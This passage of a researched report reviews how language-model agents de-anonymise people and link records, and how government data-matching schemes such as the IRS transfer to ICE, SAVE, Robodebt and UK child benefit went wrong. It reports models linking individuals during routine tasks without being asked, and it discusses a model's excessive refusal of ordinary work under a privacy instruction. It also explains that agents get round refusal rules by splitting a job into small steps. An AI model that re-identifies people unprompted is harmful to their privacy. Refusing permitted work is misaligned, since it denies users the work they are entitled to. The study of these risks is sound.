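Wen and Li also ran an agent on all 1,250 real interviews. On the first pass, it gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but 60 answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset and three to a business. The researchers repeated the searches and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 people, or 3.4%, compared with 48% for the synthetic interviews.

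The main reason is probably who the people were. The 822 had websites and had invited the public to ask them questions, and almost a third were journalists or filmmakers. In the real set, 1,000 of the 1,250 people came from the general workforce, and many of them may have little about their jobs online. Even among the 822, the models on average confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share their film credits with many others. In the real interviews, the rate was also higher for scientists than for other workers.

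The synthetic interviews also started from web pages. About half of the facts collected from those pages appeared in the conversations, so the clues were certain to match something online, whereas a real interviewee may describe a project that no website mentions.

Wen and Li also counted successes differently for the synthetic and real interviews. For the synthetic ones, a model succeeded if the right name was anywhere on its list of candidates after one run. For the real ones, they required confidence and repeated agreement, and used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, for the final checks. This explains only part of the gap, because Kimi K3 gave confident answers for about 39% of the synthetic interviews and was nearly always right.

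The 3.4% figure could be too low, because a stronger model might find people that GPT-5.4-mini missed. It could also be too high, because an agent can make the same mistake four times and no participant has confirmed a match. Li, Wen and Li counted 53 partly because they accepted a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, as a match. Researchers can be sure of the answers only for people who have already revealed themselves, and these people are easier to find than most, so Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate of the risk to the general population.

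The 3.4% also applies only to an attacker limited to the open web and the model's own memory. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, measured how much more an attacker can recover with private files. They used a small open-weight model to fill in details that people had masked in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. When the model had background documents such as court summaries and legal reports, it recovered at most 7.5% of the direct identifiers, such as names. When it also had the original judgments, it recovered up to 81.5%. An official who already holds the unredacted records may not need a powerful model to undo the masking.

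## Experiments in which language models join separate sources

In the tests on forum users and redacted interviews, an agent usually started with one person's writing and searched the web for information to link to it. An official or a company analyst often already has both sources and only needs to compare them. Ko and colleagues tested language models in both situations, starting with the Netflix ratings.

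### Film ratings and search histories

Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 users at random from the Netflix file. For each user, they created a list of two, four, six or eight films with ratings and dates to simulate an acquaintance's partial knowledge. They made the lists unreliable by changing about half of the ratings by one star and moving the dates by up to 21 days. An agent then had to work out which of the 1,000 users each list described. It could run code but not search the web, and its instructions told it only in general terms to compare films, ratings and dates.

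The researchers ran Narayanan and Shmatikov's method on the same lists. That method gives more weight to films that few people have rated, and someone must set in advance how many days apart two dates can be and still count as a match. The table shows the share of users found.

| Films known | Older method, 14 days allowed | Older method, 21 days allowed | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
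| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With four or more films, the older method already found more than 90% of users, so the agents had little room to improve on it. With two films, GPT-5 did much better than the older method. Ko and colleagues stress the gap between 79.2% and 56.0%, but the older method scored 56.0% when it allowed only 14 days' difference, and they had moved dates by up to 21 days. The fairer comparison is with 60.2%. Claude 4.5 did worse than the older method on two films, and its results varied widely between samples. It often left several candidates open, while GPT-5 chose between them using small clues such as how close the dates were. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

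The bigger change is that the attack required less skill. Two specialists designed the original, while the agents needed only general instructions in plain language. The test was easier than the original in one respect, because it involved a group of only 1,000 people. Netflix's file covered hundreds of thousands, so many more people would share any two films.

For their next test, Ko and colleagues gave the agent no list of candidates. They used search histories that the internet company AOL had published in 2006 without its users' names. The researchers removed histories in which people seemed to have searched for themselves, then picked 40 with repeated searches for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access read each history, inferred a rough profile and searched for a matching person. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could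 confirm by hand from public pages. Some had searched for details of a business that appeared in a public register, and others for a creative project or competition that a website also mentioned.

Ten out of 40 is weak evidence about AOL users in general, because the researchers chose histories full of clues. They also relied on public evidence rather than asking the searchers. But once a history is linked to a name, its searches about illness, debt or a family crisis become facts about a known person that the public pages alone would not have revealed.

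The agent found far fewer people in ordinary chatbot conversations. Ko and colleagues selected 30 conversations with private content from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions and masked the names in them. The agent identified one person. The researchers could check this answer because the sessions came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users.

### Linking people when nobody asked

Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark called InferLink to test whether a model would identify someone during routine work. Each case has two invented tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five details. Three are common, such as the type of product a customer buys, and two are distinctive, such as an unusual number of refunds.

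In one example, a shop has a purchase file and a log of anonymous product reviewers. The researchers gave the models three requests about these tables. The first was an ordinary business question about whether customers who write reviews spend more over time. The second was to find any customer who appeared in both tables. The third was to find a particular customer suspected of posting anonymous reviews to raise a product's rating.

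When the request was an ordinary question, Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases where the clues were personal habits such as refunds, 14 of 20 where they were places and times, and 16 of 20 where they were a mixture. GPT-5 linked the right person in three, five and zero cases, respectively.

The design partly explains these high rates. The researchers kept only tasks that required more than one table, so a model that compares rows may be doing what the question seems to call for. But GPT-5 completed most of the ordinary tasks while linking few people, which suggests that linking was usually unnecessary.

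The researchers then told the models not to use shared details to match records, to refuse requests to identify a particular person, and to offer analysis of groups instead. The table shows how these instructions affected linking and the share of the work completed, averaged over 60 cases for each type of request.

| Request | Model | Person linked, without → with the instruction | Task completed, without → with the instruction |
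|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 87% → 77% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 97% → 92% |
| Find anyone in both files | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 85% → 79% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 98% → 82% |
| Find a particular customer | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 87% → 82% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 99% → 45% |

For ordinary questions, the instruction prevented nearly all the linking, but completed work fell by five points for Claude 4.5 and ten for GPT-5. An office that used such a model every day would notice the drop but might accept it. The largest drop came when the user asked Claude 4.5 to find a particular customer. Ko and colleagues treat this as excessive refusal, although the instruction was arguably meant to make the model decline such requests. GPT-5 fell by only five points on the same requests and linked almost nobody, so a large drop does not seem inevitable.

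InferLink is much simpler than a real pair of files. Two people are unlikely to have similar records among only ten rows, and a match always exists. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested harder cases with near-duplicates. A high success rate on these tables therefore cannot show how many people a model would wrongly link in a file of a million.

### Profiles from a name and an employer

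Chen and colleagues tested how much an agent could collect about a person from only their full name and main affiliation. The 30 participants had been first authors at a recent computer science conference and had agreed to take part. The agent searched, read the pages it found, looked at photographs, and used each new fact to plan further searches. Between them, two annotators checked every fact and web link. Both checked about 30% of the sample, and they agreed more than 95% of the time. Three doctoral students in computer science did the same task by hand.

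| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Facts that were right | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |

The claim of over 90% accuracy in under ten minutes for less than $3 combines results from different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3 per person but took 21 minutes. GPT-4o was fast and accurate but refused to profile 30% of the people. The agent found several times as many facts as the students with each of these models, and it was also faster with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. However, the students made no mistakes, while a profile with 96 facts at 93% accuracy contains about seven false ones.

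Chen and colleagues chose academics as something close to a worst case, because universities, journals and conferences publish so much about them that they are unusually easy to profile. They then ran the agent, this time with GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them.

One volunteer had posted about cafés near work on weekdays, about another city at weekends, and about expensive restaurants in both. The agent inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and the volunteer's approximate wealth from these posts. The volunteer confirmed all three, although no single post had revealed them.

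The profiles of the 30 academics contained very little of the information people most want to protect. In a separate survey, 60 people rated health and money as the most sensitive of 17 categories, giving both the maximum score of 7. But three of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested found no health facts about any of the academics, and two found no financial facts. An agent limited to the open web mostly compiles a detailed career history, while health and financial information is held in hospital and tax registers.

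Chen and colleagues also reviewed the policies of ten large platforms that have built language models into their services (their table lists eleven). Half explicitly use what people publish as material for AI features. Given a username, most of the platforms' AI tools produced a fairly complete profile, but Reddit's and WeChat's declined. Five companies replied when the researchers reported this, and only the workplace app Feishu said it planned to take further action.

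An instruction not to profile people had almost no effect on this agent, although a similar one had worked well in InferLink. Four models received the instruction at each of four steps, and only GPT-4o ever refused, 7% of the time at the last step. Lermen pointed out that refusals are hard to enforce because the agent splits the job into small steps, such as rating a search result or copying facts from a page. In InferLink, the model could see both tables and the whole request. A rule written into a model's instructions may therefore restrain an employee using an ordinary chat assistant, but do little against someone who builds an agent like this one.

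### Matching records and columns

Before matching the people in two databases, someone has to work out which columns hold the same information. One office may call a column "date of birth" and another "DOB_2", with the day and month reversed. This is slow work, especially when nobody remembers why an old database was set up the way it was.

Language models help align the columns of separate databases. *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they did this better than COMA, an older matching program, on a database of hospital records, because they could use the written descriptions of each column. In a small test described in *LLMATCH* (2025), four people had two minutes to align two databases, and they did better when they could see a model's suggestions. But the most capable models often run only on outside companies' computers, which is a problem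 for an office that isn't allowed to send its data elsewhere.

*EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested a program that uses small open-weight language models to shortlist similar records and then pick the most likely match. It linked 99.0% of a sample of Californian political candidates to the right entry in a voter file, compared with 23.0% for the older program fastLink and 96.5% for a tool that learns from GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Many of the names differed in ways that make them hard to match by spelling, such as "Tony" for "Anthony".

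Despite those figures, the older software does well with better data, as a later test shows. In October, Dasanaike searched a file of a million North Carolina voters for people who had changed address, using only name and birth year (*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, 2026). Every method linked nearly all of these people correctly. When a fifth of the people had no match in the file, fastLink and a similar program, Splink, did better than EnsembleLink if each used its standard cut-off.

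The models did much better than the older programs where the same information appeared in different forms. They could match names written in Arabic, Chinese or Russian to their English versions, and could handle a surname typed in the first-name column. They could also match a census taker's entry "minister" to the official category "clergymen". The older programs found few or none of the matches between names in different scripts or between longer texts.

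The tool that relies on a commercial model, GPT-5.2 in the later test, cost about $245 to run on all the benchmarks, and the other tools had no fees. EnsembleLink took about ten minutes to look up 1,000 records among a million on one graphics processor. At that rate, a million lookups would take about a week.

Dasanaike also found that a model can sometimes supply a fact that an analyst would otherwise need another file to find. In Florida, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified voters' recorded race 83.8% of the time from only their full name and county. The standard method, which combines census tables of names with the area's racial make-up, was correct 78.0% of the time. The sample had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so the rates for the whole state would differ. In Lebanon, the same model correctly inferred voters' religious sect from name and locality 66.5%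 of the time, in a sample from the seven largest sects. It was correct for 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names are less distinctive.

### Why people still check the matches

Linkage software usually sorts pairs of records into matches, non-matches and doubtful pairs. In *Privacy-by-design* (Kum, Ragan and colleagues, 2025), teams of four people reviewed the doubtful pairs from two American health projects. In one, the software had found 388 matches, and the reviewers accepted 232 of the 303 doubtful pairs as matches. In the other, it had found 539 matches, and they accepted 84 of the 187 doubtful pairs.

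Without the reviewers, the first project would have missed more than a third of its 620 matches. If it had accepted every doubtful pair, it would have joined 71 pairs of records that belonged to different people. The software was a random forest, an older kind of machine learning, but a language model might have settled some of the doubtful pairs. The tool that learns from GPT's judgments already does part of the human reviewers' work, but somebody still has to check a sample of its decisions to find out how often it is wrong.

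Software can link records only as well as the details in the files allow. *Exploring the Complexity of Real‐World Health Data Record Linkage* describes an attempt to link a cancer registry to insurance claims that had few details in common with it. The best of several methods found 81% of the true matches, and 77% of its links were right. With fuller details, older software can be very accurate. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* estimates that about 99% of the links a commercial program made between patient records at two Los Angeles health systems were right, based on two reviewers' checks of 1,200 patients.

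### Files that share an identity number

Many government files identify people by the same number, so an official can join two of them with a single database command, and a language model adds nothing to the matching. The results on Hacker News accounts and Netflix ratings do not carry over here, because the hard part of those tasks was finding out who somebody was.

Not every country has such a number in every file. Germany plans to replace its census in 2031 with data from existing registers, and a law provides for adding the tax number to about 50 of them. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, doubt that all these registers will have it in time. In a pilot project, officials could assign a tax number to only about 90% of the people in the national weapons register.

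Schnell and Weiand simulated 80 million residents and used Splink to link them to artificial registers by name, birth date and similar details. Without a number shared across the registers, nearly every link was correct, but Splink missed between 500,000 and a million people per large register even under favourable conditions. They estimated that clerks would need more than 112,500 hours to resolve 450,000 doubtful cases, a year's work for about 66 people. They doubt that better AI would solve the problem, because the registers do not contain enough identifying information.

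Missing a million people is a serious error in a census, but it does little to protect any one person. The simulated linkage without a shared number still found between 91% and 99% of the true matches on average. An official looking for one resident would usually succeed, and could look up by hand anyone the linkage missed.

### What a model could add for an official

If matching is easy, a capable model may be more useful for reading the joined files. A benefit file may include a caseworker's notes, and a housing file may include letters of complaint, which an official would otherwise have to read. The AOL test suggests that a model can find the revealing details in a long, disorganized record. An official could also ask a model a question in ordinary language, such as which tenants seem to have a partner they have not declared. Until now, the official would probably have needed a programmer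 to answer that question, and the programmer might have objected.

Those advantages are plausible but unproven. The closest test with real government data is PreFer, a Dutch competition to predict births. A language model trained on plain-language versions of register records did slightly worse there than decision trees. But the original records were coded fields, which suit older methods, and the organisers had left out medical files. InferLink included plain questions, but they were about invented tables of ten rows. No public experiment appears to have given a capable language model several government files on the same people, including free text, and measured how many sensitive facts it inferred correctly.

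Agencies that already use such tools have published little about how well they work. According to Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, has a tool called ELITE that draws on government databases, data brokers and the open internet. It reportedly compiles files on individuals and scores how likely an address is to be current. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, describes it as a source of standardised addresses. The tool's exact data sources and accuracy are not public. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and ICE have not met even the government's minimal standards for disclosing their use of AI.

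Researchers could run the missing experiment without exposing real people by using Schnell and Weiand's artificial population, which already has names, addresses and family ties, and whose true links are known. They could add invented tax records, clinic visits and caseworkers' notes, then give the same files and questions to a language model, an analyst with ordinary database software, and an official with neither. Comparing their correct and false conclusions about each resident would show how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from joining the files.

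## What happened when governments matched their records

Since 2015, officials in Australia, Britain and the United States have joined files on millions of residents and acted on their conclusions. Auditors, courts and parliamentary committees later examined some of these projects, and their reports show which records the officials joined, what they inferred and where they went wrong. Most of the projects matched records by fixed rules, with no sign of AI.

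### Three waves in the United States

*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) divides the recent American effort to consolidate federal data into three waves. It began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that President Trump created in 2025 to cut federal spending. Agencies then shared data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and finally the government tried to use federal data to remove people from state voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that considers all three waves unlawful.

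The government gave its reasons in orders and court filings. In March 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". According to *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax agency (the IRS), the order was meant to remove barriers to federal workers' access to government data and promote sharing between agencies. A January order had told the Department of Homeland Security to move quickly to exclude or remove foreigners, with some exceptions. Both orders have a practical case behind them, because one agency often holds information another needs. For example, an immigration office may know that someone has to leave the country but not where that person lives.

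The first wave is the hardest to assess. DOGE gained access to files at several agencies, including the Social Security Administration, which runs the state pension system. *Privacy under siege* (Pell, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, reviews press reports of plans to consolidate the data and discusses how officials might use the combined data. Press reports also alleged that DOGE staff had run agency data through AI software. These accounts describe access and potential uses, but they do not establish which people DOGE drew conclusions about or how often it was wrong.

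### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

The second wave is much better documented because the inspector general examined the matching itself. ICE had a list of people with final orders to leave the country, and the IRS had taxpayers' addresses from their returns. Linking the two files could show where a particular person under a removal order now lived, which neither file showed alone.

US law makes tax records confidential, with exceptions. In April 2025, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement that relied on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The agreement covered people under investigation for failing to leave the country after a final removal order, and for certain other crimes. In June, ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. Its file listed names, addresses and details of removal orders, according to an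 IRS official's sworn statement reported by the news site FedScoop.

The IRS wrote a matching script that first rejected any record whose address field was blank or contained no five-digit or nine-digit number that could be a ZIP code. If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number, the script looked up that number, checked for recent activity on the account and compared the names. Otherwise, it accepted a match only when both the name and the address were the same in the two files.

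In August, the IRS gave ICE addresses for 47,289 records, less than 4% of those requested. A federal judge later found that 42,695 of the matches used the taxpayer number and held that each of those broke the law, FedScoop reported. The remaining 4,600 or so were matched by name and address, which is slower.

The script was too lax about some records and too strict about others. It accepted a street number such as 12345 as a ZIP code. It also accepted 11111 and 99999, which were placeholders in records noting that the person had refused or failed to give an address. The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of the matches, or at most about 2,400, started from an incomplete or insufficient address. But the script treated "AVENUE" and "AVE" as different addresses, and even "AVE" and "AVE." with a full stop. Even with a taxpayer number, it failed to match "John Doe" in ICE's records to "Johnmichael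 Doe" in the IRS's.

The 5% figure covers only records that the script should have rejected because ICE's own address was poor. It does not measure the share of addresses that belonged to the wrong person, and many of the records it covers may still have led to the right one. TIGTA looked for examples of faulty matching but did not count them, so the number of people the IRS confused with somebody else is unknown.

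TIGTA does not mention AI in its account of the script, and rules about ZIP codes and full stops don't require it. A language model would probably have matched the records better, as such models are good at recognising the same information in different forms. Better matching would also have given ICE more addresses, since some people were left out of the file it received only because one record had "Street" and another had "St".

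Whether AI played a part after the transfer is less clear, because little is public about ELITE, the tool ICE uses to rate addresses. The IRS told Homeland Security about the faulty records in January 2026, five months after sending them. According to the IRS, the department and ICE then confirmed that they would not look at or use the data until the lawsuits over it are resolved. When the transfer took place, ICE had also not resolved all the findings from a 2023 review of how it protects tax data. It had submitted a plan to fix them in July 2025, but the plan had no dates.

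In 2025 the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, also agreed to share enrollees' details with ICE, and a group of states sued. A health insurance file can serve the same purpose as a tax file because it also contains a recent address. By December 2026, states were objecting to sharing from a new Social Security database as well. *‘Without the person’s consent’*, a notice from EPIC, a privacy group that has sued over the consolidation, quotes a health charity's warning that fear of misuse has already kept people away from medical care. Neither EPIC nor the charity estimates how many people this affects, but the harm would occur even if nobody ever matched the records.

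### Checking voters against Social Security records

The third wave relied on SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal system about 40 years old that benefit offices used to check the immigration status of individual foreigners. In 2025, Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, let states submit names in bulk, and encouraged them to upload their entire voter rolls. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) describes the result.

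The government made its fullest defence in its September 2026 application to the Supreme Court. Solicitor General D. John Sauer wrote that the new SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states since May 2025 and had flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. He argued that without the system, ineligible voters would be harder to detect and public confidence in elections would suffer. The Court allowed the system to resume while the case continues.

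The flags amount to about one voter in 2,300. Texas ran its whole list of 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724, or one in 6,600. These counts overstate how many noncitizens the system found. According to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026), an examination of the program's effectiveness found that 22% of the people flagged were US citizens.

If that share held for all 28,635, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens. That is roughly one in 10,000 of the voters checked, so the government can fairly say that the system is right about almost everyone. But officials act on the flags, and more than one in five of those would be wrong. This tends to happen when the trait sought is rare. The other 78% may also include citizens, because some cases may remain unresolved, and any noncitizens on the voter rolls may never have voted. According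 to the groups that sued, the government had not released its own error rate by September 2026.

The mistakes also mainly affect voters who were born abroad and later became citizens. NPR reports that SAVE has been unable to confirm the citizenship of certain groups of them, probably because a record can be correct when an office creates it and out of date a few years later. Tomas Berg, in the invented payroll file, may have told only one of two offices that he had moved. Similarly, a new citizen may have told the immigration service but not the Social Security office. These records rarely go out of date for people born in the United States.

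In *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, published by the Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, Singh (2026) warns that misuse of the tool could disenfranchise Americans. Some state officials have also reported faulty data, according to ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026). The harm depends on what a state does when the tool flags someone. Asking a voter for a copy of their naturalisation certificate is a nuisance, but cancelling their registration just before an election can stop them from voting.

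An executive order of March 2026 tells agencies to combine SAVE data with other federal records into a list of adult citizens for each state. When a state checks its own roll, a mistake affects someone already registered there, but these lists could affect all adults they wrongly leave out, whether or not they are registered. The League of Women Voters and EPIC told the Supreme Court that the government has no data that could produce such lists accurately.

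Neither the government's description of SAVE nor its critics' objections, as NPR reports them, involve AI. Two changes turned SAVE into a check on 65 million people, a connection to another database and a way to upload long lists.

### Robodebt

SAVE's errors arise largely from out-of-date records. In Australia, the government drew false conclusions from two figures that could both be correct.

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that ran from early 2015 to late 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Services Australia, the agency responsible, lists four official names for successive versions of the programme. Each version compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income the tax office had on file for them. If the tax office's figure was higher, the agency asked the person to explain.

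If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed that the tax figure was right, the system wrongly spread that income evenly over a period, often the employment dates the employer had given. The website Self-Employed Australia reproduces the official inquiry's explanation of this step. The agency then worked out what benefit the person should have received each fortnight if they had really earned this even income, and demanded that the person repay the difference.

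But entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. A hypothetical waiter, for example, earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year and claimed nothing. The restaurant then closed, and he claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that he earned nothing. His employer had carelessly reported that he worked there all year.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
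|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit claimed | No | Yes |
| Income reported to the benefit office | Not required | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |

Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. If the waiter had earned the average of A$500 a fortnight throughout, he should have received A$200 less in each of the last 13 fortnights, because (500 − 100) × 0.5 = 200. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$2,600. He owes nothing, and his tax record and his reports to the benefit office are both accurate.

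Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earned the same amount throughout the period, which is especially unlikely for people who claim benefits for part of a year. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, later an expert witness to the inquiry, published an article on the method in 2017. He recalls on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that he had thought the benefit office could not possibly be using it.

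According to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, part of a Senate inquiry, the department also removed human oversight before it raised a debt, so staff could no longer catch mistakes at that stage. People had to dispute the result through an online portal. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week and affected at least 200,000 people. The Australian Senate later noted that the department had once handled 20,000 cases in a year, and that anyone disputing a debt now had to supply documents to disprove it. For old casual jobs, that could mean finding payslips from an employer that had since closed.

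The 2022 Senate report *Accountability and justice* estimated that the programme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. The debts lacked a proper basis, but some of the people may have been overpaid. Averaging could not show which ones.

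A Senate committee recommended pausing the scheme in June 2017, but the government refused. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reviewed the scheme in April 2019, he was still mostly asking for clearer letters. According to the Ombudsman's later *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*, the 2019 review found significant progress and made recommendations about how the agency explained recovery fees and averaging. The government abandoned the scheme in November 2019, after Deanna Amato had taken a test case to the Federal Court. It later cancelled the debts based on averaging and settled a class action.

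A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in 2023. In his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes its verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked agencies to make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts. That would have helped here, because Robodebt involved no hard-to-interpret AI, and the whole error was a division that anyone who knew about it could have checked by hand.

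### Travel records read as emigration

The British case began with better evidence and more care. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays child benefit to 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually stop being entitled to it, but many do not tell HMRC, which may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC estimated fraud and error in the benefit at £270 million a year, about 2% of spending, with unreported moves abroad among the common causes. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, supports the basic idea of using the Home Office's travel records to find claimants who have moved abroad.

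Those records come mainly from the passenger details that airlines send before a flight, so they show that someone intended to travel. Britain does not collect border control data when people leave, and the data on arrivals are not available on the system the Home Office uses to share data. The Home Office told HMRC that the records were not enough on their own to establish where somebody lived.

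In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen child benefit claimants, and the Home Office returned those who appeared to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked HMRC's payroll records and dropped 12% of the matches because the person appeared to be still working in Britain. HMRC stopped the benefit of the remaining 3,656, asked them for proof of residence, and judged 61% ineligible. Its other checks on child benefit find fraud or error in about 50% of cases, and its past checks on tax credits found them in about 40%, so travel data seemed to be a better guide.

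HMRC then expanded the scheme in August 2025, with three changes. It moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, because experienced staff were not yet available and it thought the check too complicated for temporary workers. For flights to most European countries, it sent people a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office data also covered absences over five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the expansion had begun.

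By the end of October, HMRC had stopped benefit payments to 23,794 claimants before asking any of them a question. At the 2026 rates, a family with two children would lose £44.95 a week.

HMRC inferred that anyone who had flown out of Britain and not flown back must live abroad. But some of the people it flagged had never left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who had booked business trips and changed their plans. Others had come home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, which the data did not cover. Residents of Northern Ireland could fly out of the province, return through the Republic of Ireland and cross the land border without leaving a record of their return. The longer period also led HMRC to question claims for children born after the parent had supposedly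 emigrated.

HMRC's chief executive gave the latest results in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September (Marks, 2026). By late July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases. It confirmed that about 14,400 people were eligible and judged about 9,300 ineligible, so 39% of the flags were correct. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people flagged were eligible, so nine flags in ten were wrong. That was a serious failure for those families, but excluding them would raise the overall share of correct flags only to about 40%.

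When the audit office counted the people whom the payroll check removed in both stages, 54% of the matches in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the expansion. Part of the drop may have come from HMRC's decision, after the complaints began, to let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. Some of those it accepted may have moved away. HMRC may also have judged some eligible people ineligible, because it ended payments to anyone who did not reply, which could include people who overlooked the letter or gave up on the 70 questions. Between February and July, the number judged ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300, as some people successfully asked HMRC to reconsider.

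HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making and that its staff took each decision to stop a payment. This did not protect the claimants much, because an employee who has only the travel record can do little except confirm what it seems to show. HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check in October, and by mid-November it had restored payments to 5,327 families.

Adding payroll records corrected many of the errors that joining the first two files had caused. Payroll records are useful because their errors are independent of those in the airline data, though they leave out the self-employed. To get a more accurate answer, HMRC looked at even more of what the state knows about each person.

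The scheme still saved money. HMRC estimates that the first expansion prevented £60 million in wrong payments, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the year. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. When HMRC resumed the scheme in March 2026, it gave people a month to reply before stopping any payment, restored the payroll check at the start, added ferry and rail data, and excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to the Republic. HMRC judged people ineligible in almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed, so the improved version is still wrong about half the time. However, a wrong flag now usually leads to a letter rather than a sudden loss of income.

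### How often the matching was right, and what AI added

The four best-documented projects differ in how much anyone knows about their accuracy.

| Project | Checked | Flagged or matched | Flags found to be wrong | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax addresses for ICE | 1.28 million records | 47,289 | Not counted | None described |
| SAVE | More than 65 million voters | 28,635 | 22% in one examination | None described |
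| Robodebt | Not given | About 433,000 people | Not counted | None; a fixed formula |
| UK child benefit, first expansion | Not given | 23,794 people | About 61% | None described; HMRC says staff decided |

Hundreds of thousands of Australians received demands for money that the state had no right to claim, and more than 14,000 British families lost a benefit they were entitled to. But these figures don't give a general error rate for government matching. Auditors looked at these projects because something had gone wrong or because they were politically controversial. Routine matches that work, or that fail without anybody noticing, don't attract inquiries.

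All four also lack a measure of recall, the share of true cases that the matching found. Officials followed up the people it flagged and had no reason to examine the rest. The British pilot could have measured recall because it began with a random sample, but HMRC investigated only the claimants whom the travel data had flagged. Nobody knows how many people had moved abroad without being flagged, or how many noncitizens SAVE has missed.

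The cases also don't measure what a capable model would add, since none of the official accounts describes the use of one. They do suggest where it might matter. Matching was rarely the obstacle. A short script could search the tax records for 1.28 million people, even though it had trouble with abbreviations. The remaining work required judgement, such as deciding from a payroll record whether somebody really has a job in Britain. HMRC dropped that check because its temporary staff could not do it. A model that could do it reliably might have spared thousands of families. It would also make it easy to open far more enquiries, and HMRC already plans to extend the period that it searches.

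When that limit disappeared in Australia, the benefit office began sending as many debt notices each week as it had previously sent in a year, using simple arithmetic and fewer people. A check by a language model might have cast doubt on the assumption that the waiter's income was even across the year. But Whiteford had raised the problem in public in 2017, and the Home Office had warned HMRC about the travel data before the pilot began. Both governments went ahead despite having the information they needed to doubt the inference.

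## Whether notice limits such inferences

HMRC could have avoided many of its child benefit mistakes by asking families about their travel, as it later did when the scheme resumed, before stopping their payments. This is the best argument for notice, because claimants know whether they still live in Britain, and airline data is a less reliable guide.

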